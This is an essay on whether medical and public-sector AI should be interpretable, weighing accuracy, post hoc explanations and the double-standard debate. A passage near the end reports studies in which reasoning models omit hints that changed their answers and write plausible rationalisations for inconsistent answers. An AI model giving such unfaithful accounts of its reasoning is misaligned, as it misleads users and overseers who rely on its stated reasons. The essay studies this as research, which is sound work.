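In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) mostly grant that readable models are less accurate but still reject London's conclusion. A diagnostic system helps patients only through what doctors do with its output. Research on algorithm aversion has found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it do well over time. This happens most among experts in the field and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. Preferring accurate black boxes may therefore itself be a "lethal prejudice".

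In the screening example, the black box found 900 of the 1,000 people with the disease and the interpretable model found 850. Suppose doctors act on 90% of the black box's correct alarms and 98% of the interpretable model's.

- With the black box, 0.90 × 900 = 810 people get treatment.
- With the interpretable model, 0.98 × 850 = 833 people get treatment.

The less accurate, interpretable model now helps 23 more people. When doctors act on 98% of its correct alarms, the black box helps more people only if they act on at least 92.6% of the black box's correct alarms.

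These percentages are invented, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard do not measure the real gap. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the black box wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 healthy people, it raises 4,950 false alarms. Doctors who dismiss a tenth of all alarms at random would miss 90 people who are ill but spare 495 healthy people a further test. Doctors who can tell true alarms from false ones would do better, so the result depends on which alarms they dismiss as well as how many.

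Some doctors have little use for the highest accuracy. In a study by Cai and colleagues that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge themselves. The three philosophers conclude that designers have a reason to build readable systems even if doctors' preference for them is a prejudice, since a system helps nobody if doctors avoid it. But a hospital could try to change that preference through training. It could also let the system refer patients without a doctor's review, in which case all 900 would reach a specialist.

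London partly meets this objection by demanding prospective trials. A trial in ordinary clinics measures what doctors and the system achieve together, so the results would be worse if doctors ignored the black box's alarms. But London asks for a comparison with standard care, and a black box could beat standard care while helping patients less than a readable model left out of the trial. Trials also come after the developer has chosen which kind of model to build. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard wrote in 2023 that even the most accurate systems lacked evidence of benefit to patients.

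Readability can also help developers before any trial begins. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. Its test scores were excellent, and only an explanation of how it classified the images exposed the fault. However, the same paper describes a 2016 US provision that exempted much decision-support software from medical device testing, provided that doctors could independently review the basis for each recommendation. A company might therefore use readability to avoid the trials that London considers essential, leaving more of the responsibility with the doctor.

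### Explanations added afterwards

A hospital might hope to keep the black box's 900 correct alarms and use post hoc explanations to persuade doctors to act on more of them. In the example, the explanations would have to raise the share doctors act on from 90% to about 93%.

Rudin thinks such explanations must be partly wrong. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be the model, and the hospital would not need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when.

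Even an explanation that matched a model's outputs could misdescribe how the model reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. She also shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky that look almost the same, although one marks the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

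Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend post hoc explanations, but first they review several experiments that count against them. In one, explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. In another, people trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones. A third found that explanations can make people more inclined to follow a machine uncritically, and in some studies people did worse with explanations than without them. Boris Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they satisfy users' wish to engage with the system but don't improve their understanding.

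An explanation can be incomplete without being false, so Rudin's argument about perfect faithfulness proves less than it seems to. "Without this haemorrhage, the grade would have been moderate" is a true statement about a network if testing confirms it, even though it could not replace the network. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring make a related point about science, where idealised models help people understand things the models do not describe exactly.

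Their main evidence is about performance. They report a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used a black-box system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate. These radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, the skill needed in the screening example. In another experiment, by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, explanations made people better at predicting how a change in the input would change the output.

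A map that marks a spot on the lung lets a radiologist look at the spot again and judge it. That may explain the gain even if the map is a poor record of how the network reached its answer. If so, maps will help less when the radiologist sees nothing unusual at the marked spot.

The evidence is also mixed on whether explanations reveal hidden faults. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine. She concedes that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this. But Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations can fail to reveal such shortcuts.

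Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that explanations can mislead, and suggest ways to limit the harm. Developers could make doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's, or wait thirty seconds for its answer. They do not think explanations solve the whole problem of opacity, so their defence of explanations is compatible with the earlier 2023 paper that Joshua Hatherley co-wrote. That paper concluded that post hoc methods could not yet resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability. Since some experiments found gains from explanations and others found harm, a hospital would have to test an explanation method with its own doctors, just as it would test the network.

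### What the public prefers

London thinks patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard acknowledge some evidence for this view. In 2021 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two citizens' juries, in which lay people deliberate on a policy question. The juries considered the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

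This comparison between fields suggests that public support for London's position may not extend to courts or employers. It does not show that the jurors would accept any black box in medicine. The jurors were also choosing between accuracy and explanation, which hospitals working with tabular records may seldom have to do.

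## Whether asking more transparency of machines than of people is a double standard

London's argument depends on a medical system being accurate. The objection to double standards also applies to decisions made in courts, banks and welfare offices, and it depends on comparing machines with the people who make those decisions now.

Its main target was *AI in the UK*, a report published in April 2018 by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee thought it "not acceptable" to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could produce a full explanation of its decisions, and it accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. It wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in certain safety-critical settings, even if those systems were less accurate. Some of its witnesses had objected that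 human decisions can be just as impenetrable.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, turned the double standard objection into a philosophical argument. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and dispute only the form the explanation should take.

### Explaining a decision by reasons

They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining a thing's behaviour. We can explain it by physics and chemistry (the physical stance), by how the thing is built and how its parts work (the design stance), or by treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs, desires and reasons (the intentional stance). Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), repeats Dennett's example of a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that the computer knows the rules and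 wants to win can rank its twenty or thirty legal moves and expect it to play one of the best few, without knowing anything about the program.

People justify their decisions from the intentional stance, by citing their beliefs and desires. A judge may say that she passed a light sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful. She isn't expected to describe the state of her neurons, which would be useless to the offender even if neuroscientists could supply it. Zerilli and colleagues add that her stated reasons may not be the real ones. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. According to a review they cite, prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as it affects jurors.

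They conclude that people should get the same kind of explanation for algorithmic decisions. One of their examples, taken from Reuben Binns and colleagues, is a car insurer that tells a driver how each factor changed her predicted chance of an accident, with a minus sign for factors that lowered it.

| Factor | Effect on predicted chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Age | − − − |
| Driving experience | − − − |
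| Keeping to speed limits | − |
| Trips at night | + + |
| Miles driven per month | + |

The insurer could add that she would have qualified for the lowest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. The Court of Justice has since suggested that this kind of answer may satisfy the GDPR.

The criticism of the Lords committee is only partly fair. The committee also thought that full technical detail would often be unhelpful, and that citizens would usually benefit more from an explanation of the information and logic behind a decision. But it wanted some regulators to be able to accept lower accuracy in exchange for a system they could inspect, and no comparable rule makes courts replace a good judge with a worse one whose reasoning is easier to follow.

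The insurer's table is a post hoc explanation, so Rudin's doubts about faithfulness apply to it. Zerilli accepts that such explanations leave out most of what a network does. He asks that they let people predict the system's outputs at least as well as people can predict human decisions from the decision-makers' explanations.

### Stakes, scale and accountability

Zerilli and colleagues want scrutiny to increase with the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They would require certification and regular performance checks for parole or medical screening, but certification alone might be enough for a system that recommends web pages. They consider several reasons for treating machines more strictly than people and reject most of them.

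One is scale, since a single algorithm can judge millions of people. They answer that a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and that wider effects mean higher stakes, which should raise the standard for people too. But by that rule, an algorithm that replaces a thousand caseworkers should face closer scrutiny than each caseworker did. The caseworkers made different mistakes, whereas the algorithm repeats the same mistake in every office, so the stakes are much higher for the algorithm than for any one caseworker.

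Another reason to ask more transparency of machines is that nobody can fine or dismiss an algorithm. Those who see a double standard reply that people need the threat of punishment because they have motives to behave badly, and machines have none. But the companies that build and sell the machines have such motives, and a court has to find out what went wrong before it can hold a company responsible.

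Defenders of human decisions also point to committees, whose members must justify their views to one another. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good justifications. They cite an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies. They admit that a queue is not a public committee. Their better point is that a committee is also more transparent than one person deciding alone, so the difference is between groups and individuals rather than between people and machines.

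Zerilli and colleagues concede that a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulators should then get the best out of it. They do not extend this concession to transparency, because they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. London draws nearly the opposite lesson from accuracy, which he thinks makes explanation less necessary.

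### Failures of design, and networks without reasons

In a reply to Zerilli and colleagues published in print in 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that the double standard is justified. Engineers can usually describe how an algorithm is built much better than neuroscientists can describe a brain, and they can change the algorithm if they dislike the result. Zerilli and colleagues agree that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Günther and Kasirzadeh respond that if more transparency is feasible for algorithms, people may ask more of them, and whoever controls the design bears more responsibility for it. They also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy and machines do not.

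Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle and the flight software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the plane was pointing too high and "decided" to correct it. This explanation leaves out what mattered most to safety engineers, that the system depended on a single sensor.

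The example shows that some failures need a design explanation, but it is weak evidence about black boxes. Engineers had written that software's rules, so investigators could find the flaw by studying the design. Reading a neural network's weights would not have led them to a comparable flaw. Investigators also need different information than a person refused a loan does. The Lords committee drew a similar distinction in *AI in the UK* between the owner of a self-driving car, who wants to know why it chose a route, and an investigator, who wants to know why it crashed. Zerilli and colleagues were mainly concerned with people subject to decisions, and an exception for investigators would weaken their argument only slightly.

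Human behaviour sometimes needs a design explanation too. Günther and Kasirzadeh describe a patient whose neurological disorder makes him swear involuntarily. To understand his swearing, we should ask about the disorder, not his reasons. They think the double standard is still justified because such explanations are more often available for algorithms than for people.

They also argue that some networks have no reasons that anyone can state. Imagine a network that decides whether a photograph contains a dog, and suppose that its answer depends heavily on this quantity:

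*x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅

Each *x* is the colour value of one pixel. Nobody can restate the formula as a belief about dogs. The network might have given a different answer if the second pixel had been blue, but knowing that may not help predict its answer for the next photograph. Dennett allows talk of beliefs and desires only where it makes behaviour predictable. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must rely on design explanations for such networks, which they do not require of one another.

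The argument works better for photographs than for the insurer's table, where every factor has a name. Even for photographs, it does not quite support a double standard. Zerilli requires explanations that let people predict what a system will do. A network that cannot be explained this way fails the standard he sets for human explanations, so a regulator could reject it without asking more of machines than of people. A design explanation would not solve this problem either, because the formula nobody understands is part of the design.

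### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

In a 2022 paper, Uwe Peters disputes what he calls the equal opacity argument, the view that human explanations are as disconnected from decisions as those of machines. He argues that a person who gives a reason not only reports on her own mind but also commits herself to acting on that reason, because others will criticise her if she does not. Philosophers call this mindshaping. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced can expect her colleagues to object. She may therefore follow her stated reason in later decisions, even if it played no part in the first.

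Peters finds support in research on choice blindness, which others cite as evidence that people do not know their own reasons. In a follow-up, participants who had defended a face they had not chosen tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiment, the altered political attitudes were still present a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

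A separate explanation program has no such effect on the system it describes. Suppose a model for predicting reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explanation program names age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. Peters adds that forcing the black box to follow the program's explanations would reduce its accuracy, which was the reason for using a black box. He also worries that people will trust machine explanations written in a human style because they assume the machine will stick to them.

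The difference Peters identifies is real, but it helps future applicants more than the one just rejected. If a judge cites age when ethnicity influenced her, and then does rely on age the next month, the first defendant has still heard a false explanation. The follow-up studies also concern faces and political opinions, and they show that an attitude persisted, not that a professional applied her stated reason consistently to new cases. Peters notes that people are seldom accused of inconsistency and infers that they usually keep to their reasons, but few applicants see how a recruiter treated the others. He knew of no study testing whether human or machine explanations better predict later decisions, and he claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent.

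Peters accepts some comparisons between AI and human minds. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that scientists can trust results from AI without full transparency, partly because their colleagues' minds are opaque too.

Peters's contrast assumes that one program decides and another explains. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the same network produces both. It generates a word at a time and takes everything written so far as input, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Experiments can test whether the text mentions what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average,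 and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Another 2025 study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, comes closer to testing commitment. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models separately whether one thing was bigger than another and whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models tended to say yes both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. They found this kind of rationalisation in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages matter less than the method, which an employer or a court could use on any system.

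The two results are compatible, since a model can be consistent and still leave out a hint that influenced it. Peters's objection therefore applies only partly to language models. A model's written reasons can shape the answer that follows, but colleagues' disapproval doesn't hold it to those reasons in the next case, as it can a person. The reasons constrain its next answer only if developers train it to be consistent or someone includes them in its input.

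Some authors think the reasons given for a decision need not have motivated anyone. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that a justification should be judged by the quality of its reasons, whether or not the decider had any motives. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish the reasons that motivated a decider from the reasons that count in favour of a decision, and recommend that designers aim for systems whose decisions can be justified. This approach suits a disputed diagnosis, where the evidence about the patient settles the matter, but it is less suited to detecting discrimination. Lack of experience may be a good reason to reject a woman for a job, yet giving that reason can hide the fact that the system accepted men with no more experience than she had.

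### Whether human opacity is safer

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, accepts that people are as opaque as machines but argues that there is still reason for concern because of what the hidden process might do. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments and work in much the same way, so people have long experience of how other people behave. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals.

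Hill's extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the universe into paper clips because this fulfils its instructions. Nothing hidden in a human official's mind would lead to that decision. His more ordinary example is discrimination. Human racism takes familiar forms, but a machine's discrimination might take new forms and be concealed in new ways. Hill would be just as strict with people if new kinds of human appeared who varied as much as AI systems do. He denies that his position is a double standard, since he judges both people and machines by how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are.

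This gives a good reason to want more assurance about machines than about people, but inspection is not the only way to get it. Academics from the University of Edinburgh told the Lords committee that regulators should license critical AI systems by standardised tests, whatever the mechanism inside. London's proposals for medicine are similar. How much such tests can show is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is

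(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that makes dangerous mistakes in 3 of every 10,000 cases has about a 5% chance of making none in 10,000 tests. So 10,000 tests without a dangerous mistake would be good evidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. A system that handles a million cases a year could still make up to 300 such mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the cases the system will meet, and Hill's point about uniformity matters here. A medical exam can be short because examiners rely on everything that doctors have in common. They do not check whether a candidate reads X-rays by looking for the word "portable". Testers cannot assume as much about a machine, since one of the networks Rudin describes had learned to do this.

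Machines are easier to test than people, though. Testers can run the same file through a system a thousand times, changing only the name or the ethnicity, and the version they test can be the one that every hospital uses. Nobody can do this with judges, who remember cases and are less uniform than Hill suggests. For a fixed system with a narrow task, such as grading retinal photographs, thorough testing could address most of Hill's concern. Testing would help much less with a system that acts in many different settings or that its maker keeps changing. Inspecting such a system would help only if someone could understand what they saw.

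### The institutions around a decision

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that comparing a brain with a neural network leaves out the institutions in which people reason. He thinks organisations that automate decisions about people's rights and opportunities should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify those decisions. He bases this on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people who exercise public power owe citizens a justification that citizens could accept.

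*Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor, whose clients often accept advice without hearing every factor behind it. The solicitor, however, works under professional rules and must be ready to justify the advice. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that outsiders can often explain a person's decision by social norms that the person never mentions, but have no comparable knowledge about AI.

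Zerilli and colleagues had already argued that appeals are narrow and that committees accept poor reasons. This weakens Maclure's account of institutions, but his contrast between people and machines remains, because even a narrow appeal lets someone else question the decision. Maclure does not insist on interpretable algorithms, and he thinks institutional solutions are often more trustworthy than technical ones. A hospital using an opaque system could publish the system's test results, hear complaints and have a specialist examine the patient again. A parole board would find it harder to make up for the opacity. An appeal court can ask a judge why a previous conviction weighed so heavily, but a board that relied on a black box could report only the score, its error rate and which changes to the file would have altered the score, unless it decided the case again itself.
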